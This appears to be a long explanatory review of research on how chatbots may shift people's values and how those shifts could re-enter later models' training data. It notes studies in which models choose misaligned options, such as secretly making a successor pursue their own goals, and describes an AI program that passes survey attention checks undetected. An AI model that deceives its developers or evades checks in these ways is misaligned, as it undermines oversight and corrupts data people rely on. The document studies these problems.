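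Researchers can't adjust for differences between people that they haven't measured, such as a fear of being judged. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Those who chose the AI expected it to be much less judgemental. In two experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned everyone a partner for a five-minute text conversation, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked with an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked with a person.

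Using AI makes people more likely to use it again. A heavy user may have begun with a slight preference for chatbots that grew with each conversation, so comparing heavy and light users mixes their original differences with the effects of AI.

Random assignment solves this problem, but an experiment that gives chatbots to people who would rather avoid them may misjudge the effect on those who seek them out. In one study, participants rated the AI's support clearly above a human's only if they had chosen the AI, although a language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not participants had chosen it.

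### Other causes coincide with chatbots

A comparison of people's views before and after ChatGPT's release would count the effects of other events as effects of AI. ChatGPT appeared three weeks after the American midterm elections of 2022 and about five weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Wars, inflation and more elections affected people's views while chatbots were spreading.

A small effect is also easy to miss within a larger trend. In the towns that DellaVigna and Kaplan studied, the vote shifted by 3.5 percentage points between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000. They estimate that Fox News added 0.15 to 0.2 points to the Republican share nationally, about a twentieth of that shift. They could detect this effect only because some towns received the channel before others.

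### Non-users read AI-written text too

In an invented example, support for paying family carers rises over three years by 8 points among chatbot users and by 5 points among non-users. If the non-users' change is the background trend, AI accounts for 3 of the users' 8 points. But if 2 of the non-users' 5 points came from AI-written text they read, the background trend is 3 points, and AI accounts for 5 of the users' 8.

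If *T* is the background trend, *U* is AI's effect on users and *N* is its effect on non-users, the comparison gives

$$(T + U) - (T + N) = U - N$$

Subtracting removes the background trend, but it also removes any influence that reached both groups equally. Researchers call *N* a spillover. It can be positive, or negative if people who dislike AI turn against positions they associate with it. The same survey results fit all of these cases:

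| How AI affected non-users | Background trend | Effect on users | Result of the simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Raised their support by 2 points | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Lowered their support by 1 point | 6 | 2 | 3 |

If half the population uses chatbots, the second case implies that AI raised average support by 3.5 points. A researcher who assumed no spillover would estimate only 1.5 points. As AI-written text spreads, the difference between users and non-users could shrink while AI's total influence grows.

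### AI can change views without arguing for them

AI also affects people's work and is constantly in the news. A woman might start to favour higher unemployment benefits because a chatbot's answers lean that way, because she has watched a chatbot do part of her job, or because she has read about layoffs.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, tested how using AI for work affects political views. In July 2023, they gave three tasks to 1,041 working-age UK adults with ChatGPT accounts. Participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complex text. The researchers asked about half of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and the rest to work without it.

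Afterwards, people in the ChatGPT group placed themselves further to the left and supported government-provided training more. They were no more afraid of losing their own jobs, and they were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat or want the government to limit it. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these people expected to benefit from AI themselves but recognised that others might lose out. If so, their politics changed because they saw what ChatGPT could do, not because it expressed a political view.

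The experiment can't rule out that ChatGPT's wording influenced people, because those who saw its abilities also read its answers. Another group could read the same answers labelled as a colleague's work, which would keep the wording but remove the evidence of what AI can do.

The political shift may also be superficial. The researchers asked people to place themselves on the left or right after asking about social policy, and they suspect that some placed themselves further left to be consistent with the answers they had just given. The effects also varied between groups, with support for unemployment benefits rising about 0.3 points on a five-point scale among men and falling by about the same amount among women.

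If automation leads people to support worker retraining, later models may learn that view from them. But people would have formed it in response to AI's economic effects, not adopted it from an earlier model. A survey that records only the rise in support can't show which of these caused it.

### AI may be answering the surveys

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that fills in online surveys using o4-mini, an OpenAI model. The program gave each simulated person an age, income, education and home state, kept track of earlier answers, and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8 per cent of attention checks in 6,000 trials. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time.

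The program also gave answers that reflected the model's own leanings. On a questionnaire about people's appetite for chaos, it never agreed with two of the statements, no matter which person it was simulating. Westwood thinks the model's safety guardrails probably contributed. If many survey responses came from such programs, the public could appear to adopt a model's values even though people's actual values hadn't changed.

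When AI answers surveys meant for people, the size of the error depends on how common its responses are and how much they differ from people's. If AI gave 5 per cent of the responses and its support for a policy was 20 points higher than people's, average support would appear to rise by 1 point. If it gave 1 per cent, the apparent rise would be 0.2 points. Surveys from before 2022 would contain almost no AI responses, so the error would look like a change in opinion that began with chatbots.

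Westwood showed that AI can complete surveys undetected but acknowledged that there is no precise measure of how often it does. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping a credible account on a survey company's panel over time. They also object that he withheld his code.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study that found text probably not written by a human in fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. The figure was about 16 per cent for 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. This evidence is fairly reassuring about most companies, but the study recruited people with good records on earlier surveys. The survey company Prolific also funded the study and supplied the detection tool, which outside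 researchers can't test. Rothschild and a co-author have ties to Prolific, one as a former adviser and the other as an employee.

Real people who answer with AI's help are probably a bigger problem. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3 per cent said they had used AI for open-ended questions. If a woman pastes "What do children owe their parents?" into a chatbot and submits its reply, the survey records the chatbot's values as hers. This is the text route in a survey. Researchers can avoid it by interviewing people face to face or studying behaviour, such as voting or how many children people have.

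### What researchers could do with television

DellaVigna and Kaplan studied votes in 9,256 American towns. Cable companies had added Fox News in about 20 per cent of these towns by November 2000, four years after its launch. Cable systems could carry only a limited number of channels, so the timing depended partly on when each company reached a deal with Fox. AT&T Broadband offered the channel in 32.5 per cent of its towns, while Adelphia, which reached a deal later, offered it in 7.5 per cent. Neighbouring towns often received it in different years for reasons unrelated to their politics.

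The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in comparable towns without it. DellaVigna and Kaplan checked whether the towns that got the channel were already becoming more Republican than the others, and found no such difference from 1988 to 1992 or from 1992 to 1996. The Republican share also rose in Senate elections, most of which the channel hardly covered. This suggests a general shift to the right rather than a preference for one candidate.

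Even this study left the effect on each viewer uncertain. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News persuaded between 3 and 28 per cent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, depending largely on how they counted viewers. Some of the extra Republican votes came from conservatives who would otherwise not have voted, rather than from people who changed their minds.

La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, studied something closer to a value. The television network Globo reached different parts of Brazil in different years, partly because governments gave broadcasting licences to their political allies. Its popular soap operas showed very small families. Across 115 of them, 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and 21 per cent had one.

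Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes published results showing that where women could receive Globo, they were 0.5 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year. That difference is 5 per cent of the average, and about the same as the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling. Globo's arrival accounted for about 7 per cent of Brazil's overall fall in fertility, so most of the fall had other causes.

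In a 2008 draft, La Ferrara and colleagues found that birth rates hadn't begun to fall before Globo's signal arrived. Birth rates also didn't respond to Globo's arrival in neighbouring areas, which suggests its influence didn't spread far beyond the places that received it. A rival network that showed programmes from Mexico and the United States had no significant effect, so the content of Globo's programmes probably mattered. The census recorded births but not attitudes, so we can't tell from it whether women came to value small families more or became more willing to act on what they already wanted.

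### Why chatbots offer fewer comparisons

ChatGPT reached most countries at once through a public website, so researchers can't compare towns that got it early with towns that got it years later for unrelated reasons. People vary a great deal in how much they use it, but they largely choose this themselves, so heavy and light users may already have had different values. Chatbot answers are also harder to study than the soap operas La Ferrara and colleagues analysed, which were the same for every viewer, because each user gets different answers in private.

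Comparing whole towns also let DellaVigna and Kaplan capture indirect influence. If a Fox News viewer persuaded a neighbour who never watched, the neighbour's vote counted towards the channel's effect. Posts that people write with a chatbot, by contrast, can reach readers anywhere, so a comparison of towns could miss some of their influence.

A company or school authority could recreate some of these conditions by introducing a chatbot in randomly chosen offices or schools first. It could also measure spillover by giving access to half the staff in some offices and to nobody in others, then comparing the views of people without access in the two kinds of office. Any difference would come from having colleagues who use the chatbot.

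### Randomising who uses AI

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month trial with 600 to 900 adults. One group would have ordinary access to a chatbot, another would have a version instructed to present several perspectives, and a control group would have neither. The researchers would measure positions on eight to ten policy areas at the start, after three months and after six. The proposal includes the caveat that the control group might use other chatbots.

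With 200 to 300 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more, although adjusting for people's starting views would let it detect smaller ones. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's default history summaries shifted opinions by 0.14 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small would take about 800 people in each group without the adjustment.

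Since researchers can't easily keep people away from chatbots, they could instead encourage a random half to use one more, for example with a free subscription and weekly reminders. They could then estimate the effect of using it from

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{difference in values between the two groups}}{\text{difference in the share who use it}}$$

Suppose 70 per cent of the encouraged group use a chatbot regularly, compared with 40 per cent of the others, and the groups' average value scores differ by 0.6 points. The estimated effect of regular use is 2 points (0.6 ÷ 0.3). This estimate applies only to people who took up regular use because of the encouragement. It assumes that the encouragement changed values only by increasing regular use, and that encouraging one person did not affect other participants.

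According to Kreitmeir and Raschky, Chen and Yang used a similar design in China, randomly giving internet users tools to get around censorship. Access alone didn't increase demand for less censored information, but access combined with encouragement to use it changed people's political beliefs. A trial that only offers people a chatbot might therefore find little effect because few of them use it.

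Researchers have run randomised trials lasting several weeks, but mostly to study relationships and wellbeing. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who used the companion app Replika with people who did another daily task. The researchers checked screenshots, paid bonuses for regular use and invited participants to a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial ended. This kind of trial can measure the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one, and could include a values questionnaire.

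In a 28-day trial run with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to discuss personal topics, other topics or whatever they liked with ChatGPT. People came to prefer talking to AI about personal issues only when their conversations turned personal. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), also based on a four-week trial with 981 participants, measured outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. Everyone in Shi and colleagues' trial used ChatGPT, so it shows how kinds of use differ from each other, but not how they differ from no use.

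### Randomising the model

Developers could also give different versions of a model to randomly chosen users. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind, in which 2,028 UK adults talked with a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and friendly and others cold and formal. After a month, belief that AI is conscious was 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale among people who had talked with the warm versions. In a separate trial with only one conversation per person, the difference a month later was 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

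A month of conversations may change beliefs that a single conversation doesn't. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the long or the short trial, so comparing the two trials is less reliable than comparing the warm and cold versions within each.

A similar trial could test values by giving one group a model that puts slightly more weight on duty to family and another group one that puts slightly more on independence. If the groups' values moved apart over six months, the models' values must have influenced them. The trial wouldn't need anyone who had never used AI, but it would miss any effect that both models shared. Participants would also have to give informed consent.

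### Bans, outages and older surveys

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, France and Austria. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Other measures of their output didn't change significantly. Italians also made more use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) adds that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant powered by OpenAI, remained available. *Beyond Code* (2025) also used the ban to study software development, comparing Italy with France or Portugal.

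These studies measured work, and the same ban would have been a weak test of values. Suppose one Italian in ten used ChatGPT regularly, it had shifted those users' survey answers by 2 points, and 60 per cent of that shift faded during the ban. The national average would change by 0.12 points (0.1 × 2 × 0.6), too little to detect in a survey of 10,000 people, which has a margin of error of about 1 point. Surveying only regular users would help, but many of them might get around the ban.

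Chatbot outages usually last only hours, which is too short for people's values to change much but long enough to affect what they write. If posts on a forum became less partisan during an outage and returned to normal afterward, that would be evidence for the text route, because it would suggest that people had been posting AI-written text.

Researchers could use surveys that have followed the same people since before ChatGPT's release to check whether those who later took up chatbots were already changing before 2022, as DellaVigna and Kaplan did for towns that later received Fox News. If the values of users and non-users had moved in parallel for years and diverged only after the users took up chatbots, earlier differences between them would be a less likely explanation. But people might also take up chatbots because of a change in their lives, such as a new job, that affects their values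 too. This method also wouldn't detect influence that reached non-users.

### Following an unusual view

The study of Brazilian soap operas also looked at babies' names. According to Conversable Economist, an area's 20 most popular names had a 33 per cent chance of including the name of a main character from that year's soap operas if people there could receive Globo, and an 8.5 per cent chance if they couldn't. These names tend to be unusual in Brazil, so a general change in family life would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

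A chatbot might leave similar evidence if one model often used an argument or comparison that was rare elsewhere. If that model's users began repeating it in face-to-face interviews while users of other chatbots didn't, an election or a war would be unlikely to explain the difference. The evidence would be stronger if the argument or comparison became common only after a new version of the model introduced it. Yakura and colleagues did something similar with words such as "delve".

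Values are hard to trace to AI because models learn them from people. A preference for individual freedom over family duty could come from a chatbot, television, school or friends. Tracing works best for unusual views, but the feedback loop mostly concerns common ones.

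## How does changed or AI-written text reach later models?

When a conversation with a chatbot shifts someone's values, a later model can learn the new view only if that view appears in material that developers collect and training makes the model's behaviour reflect it. Researchers know far more about the text route, where a chatbot did the writing, than about the mind route, where it changed the writer's views, because software can often recognise an AI's writing style but not an opinion that an AI helped to form.

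### How much of the web is AI-written

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated how much new writing on the web involves AI. They sampled the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, aiming for 10,000 addresses from each of 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025. They took only one address per site, so that large sites wouldn't dominate, and used the earliest saved copy. From each page they kept the longest paragraph, discarding it if it had fewer than 100 words or wasn't in English.

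A commercial detector, Pangram v3, then classed each text as AI-generated, AI-assisted or human. By mid-2025, about 35 per cent of newly published websites were classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from almost none before ChatGPT. The researchers chose Pangram after comparing four detectors on texts of known origin. It made no mistakes on passages of more than 50 words, although they tested only 20 AI and 20 human texts in each length range.

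Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether six commonly feared effects of AI text were worse in months with more of it. Pages in those months were more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive in tone (0.56). The researchers found no significant relationship between the amount of AI text and the other four problems, which were factual errors, missing links to sources, padded writing and a uniform style. However, 83 per cent of the Americans they surveyed about style believed that individual styles were disappearing.

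Correlations across months are weak evidence here, because AI text increased throughout the period and would correlate with anything else that increased. Comparing AI pages directly with human ones avoids that problem. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning, pairs of AI pages averaged 0.070 and pairs of human pages 0.053. The AI average is about a third higher, but randomly chosen pages had little in common in either group. Tone differed more, with a positivity score of 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for human ones.

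Some of that cheerfulness may come from the kind of site that uses AI, since sales copy tends to be cheerful whether a person or an AI writes it. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found that sites consisting mostly of AI text were more likely than others to sell goods or services and less likely to be personal.

Later studies count old web pages as well as new ones. Most use Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that scans the public web about once a month and supplies much of the text in training corpora. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million of its pages and corrected for detector errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before ChatGPT. It estimates that 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January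 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of English-language pages from the same archive in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share of English-only pages at 32.8 per cent a month later. Both teams used an open version of the Pangram detector, but Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little main text, added a second detector and adjusted for AI text that the detectors miss. These choices probably explain part of the gap, but the estimates still differ threefold, so nobody should rely on any single total.

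| Study | What it counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those with a date after ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | About 24% |
| He and Govindan | Sites that are mostly AI text, January to July 2026 | At least 20.9% |

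The figures for new pages agree with each other more closely than the figures for all pages. However, Pew Research Center, which published Bestvater and colleagues' essay, notes that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date and that the dated pages aren't a random sample.

The AI-written share of new pages may already have stopped growing. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the firm Graphite, which found that mostly AI-generated articles have made up around half of new English-language articles since early 2025. This is compatible with the accelerating rise that Visokay and colleagues found. If half of new pages are AI-written and a quarter of existing pages are, each month's additions still raise the overall share.

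All these surveys concern the text route. Even there, a detector may flag a post in which a chatbot only polished the wording of something the writer has always believed. The share of AI text on the web therefore doesn't measure how far the values expressed there have shifted.

### From the web to a training corpus

A corpus differs from the web because developers discard most of what they collect. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the process for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers began with 252.6 billion web documents. They removed spam, adult sites, repetitive pages, pages of unsuitable length and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, less than 4 per cent of the original number. They then sampled from these by topic and quality. Web pages made up 76 per cent of the final text, and academic documents and computer code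 made up most of the rest.

The corpus also drew only on crawls up to the end of 2024, and most of the 104 crawls were from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that about 2 per cent of crawled pages contained AI text in early 2023 and about 11 per cent did in January 2025. If a fifth of a corpus's web pages came from crawls in that period, and 6 per cent of those pages contained AI text, the share across all its web pages would be just over 1 per cent. When several pages were nearly identical, the Olmo 3 developers kept the most recently crawled copy, which favours newer text. A corpus that runs to 2026 would contain much more AI text.

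Filtering can raise or lower the share. If *s* is the AI share of the pages collected, and an AI page is *k* times as likely as a human page to pass the filters, the share afterwards is

$$s' = \frac{k\,s}{k\,s + 1 - s}$$

If AI pages made up 24 per cent of the pages before filtering, filters that kept them half as often as human ones would reduce their share to 14 per cent, while filters that kept them twice as often would raise it to 39 per cent.

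Filtering could lower or raise the share of AI text in training data. Filters that favour well-connected or institutional sites would lower it. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on about 6 per cent of .edu and .gov pages, compared with 29.5 per cent of .com pages. But some filters are trained on AI text as an example of good writing. Some of the examples used to train Olmo 3's quality filter came from WildChat's ChatGPT logs and from UltraChat, another set of chatbot conversations, so the filter might favour pages that sound like a chatbot.

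The developers of FineWeb, a widely used corpus built from Common Crawl, gave a language model an even more direct role. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), a model rated half a million snippets for educational quality, and the developers trained a less compute-intensive program to imitate its ratings across the rest. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that the resulting educational subset has 1.3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion in the full version. A model's ratings can therefore shape a corpus even when people wrote all of its text.

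*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced one kind of machine-made text from the web into FineWeb, a released corpus. Nepenthes is a program that traps AI companies' crawlers in a maze of automatically generated pages. Common Crawl had captured 36 of these pages in two crawls, and one of them was among the 443 million FineWeb documents from the same crawls. That page was close to nonsense, yet FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5 per cent confidence. Only about 3 per cent of the captured pages survived, but the rate is probably higher for fluent chatbot writing, which has far fewer of the flaws that filters screen for.

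Filters also affect whose views enter the record. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. If person *i* writes a share *w* of the text that survives and has shifted by *d* points, the shift in the record is

$$D = \sum_i w_i\,d_i$$

The third link can exaggerate a change in values as well as weaken it. Suppose chatbots move a tenth of the population by 2 points and nobody else, so the population's average shifts by 0.2 points. If those people write 30 per cent of the surviving text, the record's average shifts by 0.6 points, three times as much. If they write almost nothing in public, it hardly shifts.

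### Conversations, ratings and text made to order

Conversations with chatbots can reach training by a shorter path, because the company that runs the chatbot already holds them. Whether it uses a particular conversation depends on its terms, the type of account and the user's settings. These conversations leave out everyone who doesn't use a chatbot. If half the population uses one and shifts by 2 points while the other half doesn't change, the conversations would reflect a 2-point shift, although the population's average moved by only 1.

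Training on conversations can pass on values by both routes. The user's messages may capture a changed view (the mind route), while the chatbot's replies pass on the earlier model's values directly (the text route). Many messages, such as most requests for recipes, express no values at all.

Ratings can influence a model more than the same amount of web text does, because developers use them to choose between possible answers. But people prefer answers that take their side, so a change in ratings might mean that users have come to value independence more, or only that the newer model is better at agreeing with them. Developers can also have a model judge which answer is better, in which case users' changed values don't affect that step.

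Developers also increasingly use models to generate training text. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to have little effect on post-training, because developers mostly use newly generated data or data from simulated environments at that stage. This protects post-training from drift in public writing, but an earlier model that generates the new data can pass its leanings to the next model without any person in between.

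Some AI-written text influences chatbots' answers without any training, because a chatbot that searches the web bases its answer on the pages it finds. For one set of questions, *RAG Collapse* (2026) classed as AI-generated 38.9 per cent of the references that ChatGPT cited in January 2026 and 42.7 per cent of those it cited that June. A page that one model wrote last week can therefore shape another model's answer today. This effect lasts only as long as the page stays in the search results, whereas a value learned in training would also appear in conversations without a search.

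### Learning a belief from everyday reactions

A model still has to learn the views in its training data, but developers rarely need to state a value outright for it to do so. Most human writing reveals values indirectly, through what people notice, complain about or take for granted. An October 2026 study suggests that models can learn from such hints.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theory in cognitive behavioural therapy that people's core beliefs about themselves influence their immediate thoughts, how they cope, what they remember and how they explain events. For example, someone who believes she is incapable might react to a late bus by thinking she always gets these things wrong.

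The researchers had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday situations as someone holding one of six beliefs might, with about 343 reactions for each belief. The beliefs were being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. Words naming a belief appeared in no more than 1.2 per cent of the reactions. The researchers then trained copies of ten open chat models, each copy on the reactions for a single belief. They tested the copies with a questionnaire written by clinicians, which describes 96 situations and offers six replies to each, one for every belief. The main results came from five kinds of question absent from the training, such as what the person would do or why the event had happened.

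Before training, the models chose replies expressing any given belief 16.7 per cent of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. Afterwards they chose the trained belief 31 to 41 per cent of the time. Training on neutral reactions didn't produce the same effect. The models also moved further towards the trained belief than towards others that were equally negative or positive, so a general turn towards gloom or cheerfulness couldn't explain the whole increase.

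The beliefs also affected unrelated tasks. The researchers gave the models factual questions with "I don't know" as an option. The training data contained no such questions. Models trained to believe they were incapable chose that option 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to believe they were capable, counting only questions that both could answer correctly without it.

A model can take on a belief from text that it has no reason to treat as its own, which includes most ordinary web text. In one model, training on the reactions as its own replies shifted answers by 22.0 points. Presenting the same sentences as the thoughts of a person called Sam shifted them by 16.5 points, and presenting them as examples on a therapy worksheet shifted them by 11.2. But swapping some of the reactions for ones written from a different belief made the model's lean towards the original belief less distinct,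 and did so more than swapping in neutral reactions. The web is full of people who disagree, which should weaken the effect of any one group's change of view.

These beliefs concern the self, so the study doesn't show that a model would learn a view about family duty in the same way. The training was also concentrated, with up to eight passes through a few hundred reactions that all came from one belief. When the models played other roles, including a helpful assistant, they kept 44 to 88 per cent of the shift. Wu and colleagues trained finished chat models and didn't test whether later post-training would remove the beliefs.

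### How writing about AI affects a model's behaviour

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested learning from a corpus more directly in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch. They asked whether a model behaves worse if its corpus describes AI systems behaving badly. Films, novels and safety research all contain such descriptions, and a model that learns to predict them might also predict bad behavior from AI assistants, including itself.

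The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text with most discussion of AI removed, which meant replacing about 9 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. The other two each learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, including news reports, research papers and science fiction, that made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one model's artificial documents, the AI characters behaved as their developers would want, and in the other's they didn't.

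The models then answered 4,174 questions that described a dilemma and offered one aligned and one misaligned choice. For example, a model designing its successor could make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
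|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI from ordinary web text made the model choose misaligned options less often, so that discussion had affected its behaviour even though it gave no instructions. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to other situations. Adding bad examples raised the rate of misaligned choices by only 6 points, and had no effect in situations that the documents hadn't covered.

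Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made misaligned choices 34 per cent of the time, and the one with added stories of aligned AI did so 9 per cent of the time. The gap between these two models was 36 points before post-training and 25 points after, so roughly 70 per cent of it remained. The comparison is approximate because the instruction could have affected the two models differently.

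After post-training, however, the model that had read extra stories of misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. This result contradicts a simple model of the loop, in which a shift in a corpus always produces a smaller shift in the same direction.

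The timing of text in training also matters. Adding the good stories only in the last 1 per cent of the base model's training used about a tenth as much artificial text as adding them throughout. After post-training, the model trained on the stories only at the end made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model trained on them throughout. If developers save recent or carefully selected writing for the end of training, the values in that writing could influence the model far more than its share of the corpus suggests.

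In the experiment, each question in the first set had about 2,800 documents on either side that dealt with similar situations. A gradual change in how people write about caring for parents would be much more diffuse. The models were also small, the researchers trained each version only once, and the questions concerned how an AI should behave. Still, this is the closest anyone has come to testing the fourth link with a full training run, and it found that text can change a model's choices in ways that survive at least some post-training.

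### How post-training can break the loop

Developers can write down the values they want and train the model to follow them, whatever its corpus says. Suppose *c* is the position that the corpus would give a model on the earlier scale, where 10 means that duty to a parent comes first, *t* is the developer's target and *h*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly post-training pulls the model to that target. The finished model's position is

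$$v = (1 - h)\,c + h\,t$$

If *h* is 0.9 and public writing drifts from 5 to 4, the model moves by 0.1. If the developer changes the target from 5 to 4 while the corpus stays the same, the model moves by 0.9. Stronger post-training therefore reduces the loop's effect and gives more influence to whoever chooses the target.

Tice and colleagues' comparison of ordinary text with aligned stories would correspond to an *h* of only about 0.3. Companies' own post-training may well have a stronger effect. Tice and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning or constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, and they say both are now common at leading companies. They also note that their safety examples mostly dealt with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while their questions dealt with deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training is probably weakest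 on subjects its examples don't cover.

That could leave the corpus with considerable influence over everyday values. A company may train its model thoroughly to refuse help with weapons but never give it an example about an ageing parent. It may also train the model on a written principle that leaves much undecided, such as giving balanced advice. The model may then learn what counts as balanced from how people usually write about the subject. When the public's sense of balance shifts, the same principle could produce different answers.

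Cutting the link also requires keeping the target outside the loop. If developers revise it to match user ratings, or rely on raters whose views chatbots have shaped, the influence returns through *t*. The people who write the principles use chatbots too. Even then, a written target has an advantage over a corpus of billions of documents, because if the company publishes it, outsiders can read it and notice when it changes.

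### Why model collapse is a different problem

Model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024, is the loss of rare content when models learn repeatedly from the output of earlier models. It can start by chance. Suppose one passage in every thousand about caring for parents makes a particular religious argument, and a model reproduces that frequency exactly. If the next model learns only from *n* passages that the first one wrote, the chance that none of them contains an argument with frequency *p* is

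$$(1 - p)^n$$

For a thousand passages, the chance that the argument is missing is 37 per cent. If it is missing, neither the next model nor its successors will be trained on it.

Adding human writing in each round can bring the argument back, which helps explain why *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* found that human data had a stabilising effect. The open web also differs from the simplest case because its AI text comes from many models. Dolezal and colleagues say it is an open question whether collapse would still occur there.

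Values can shift without collapse. If the share of writers who put duty to a parent first falls from 70 to 60 per cent, both views remain common, and a model can learn both accurately. Collapse can also leave average values unchanged, for instance when rare arguments disappear equally from both sides. Human writing from 2026 would help prevent collapse as much as writing from 2016 does, but only the 2016 writing is certain to predate the influence of modern chatbots on people's values.

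## When would the loop settle a population on a false belief?

If later models do learn what earlier ones taught people, the loop can run many times, and one round is not enough to show its long-term effect. Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model of the long run, in which one AI and a population of people estimate the same unknown quantity. Under some conditions, the AI and the people all become certain of a wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues call this lock-in, which they define as confident false beliefs becoming entrenched across a population.

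Their model concerns facts, so take a factual question: how many hours of care a week does a frail parent living at home need?

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a woman has looked after her father for a month and estimates the answer at about 30 hours. She tells a chatbot, which takes her experience into account. When she later asks it the same question, it also answers 30, and she becomes surer. But its answer was partly based on her own estimate, so she has counted the same month of experience twice.

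In the model, every participant, human or AI, makes one new observation each round. The observations scatter randomly around the true number. Each participant has a private estimate, based only on their own observations, and a combined estimate, which also uses what others reported in the previous round. Each estimate has a precision (the inverse of its variance), which measures how confident the participant is. If *p* and *μ̂* are the precision and value of the private estimate, and *q* and *ν̂* those of the combined one, participant *i* updates as follows:

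$$q_{i,t+1} = p_{i,t+1} + \sum_j W_{ij}\,q_{j,t}$$

$$\hat\nu_{i,t+1} = \frac{p_{i,t+1}\,\hat\mu_{i,t+1} + \sum_j W_{ij}\,q_{j,t}\,\hat\nu_{j,t}}{q_{i,t+1}}$$

*W*<sub>ij</sub> is how much *i* trusts *j*. If the woman's trust in the AI is 0.1 and the AI is as confident as someone with 200 observations, she counts its view as 20 observations. Her new estimate averages her own evidence and the AI's view, weighted by confidence.

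Adding up confidence this way is correct only when the sources are independent. Here they aren't, because the AI's view already includes what she told it earlier, and she doesn't subtract that.

### Where the threshold lies

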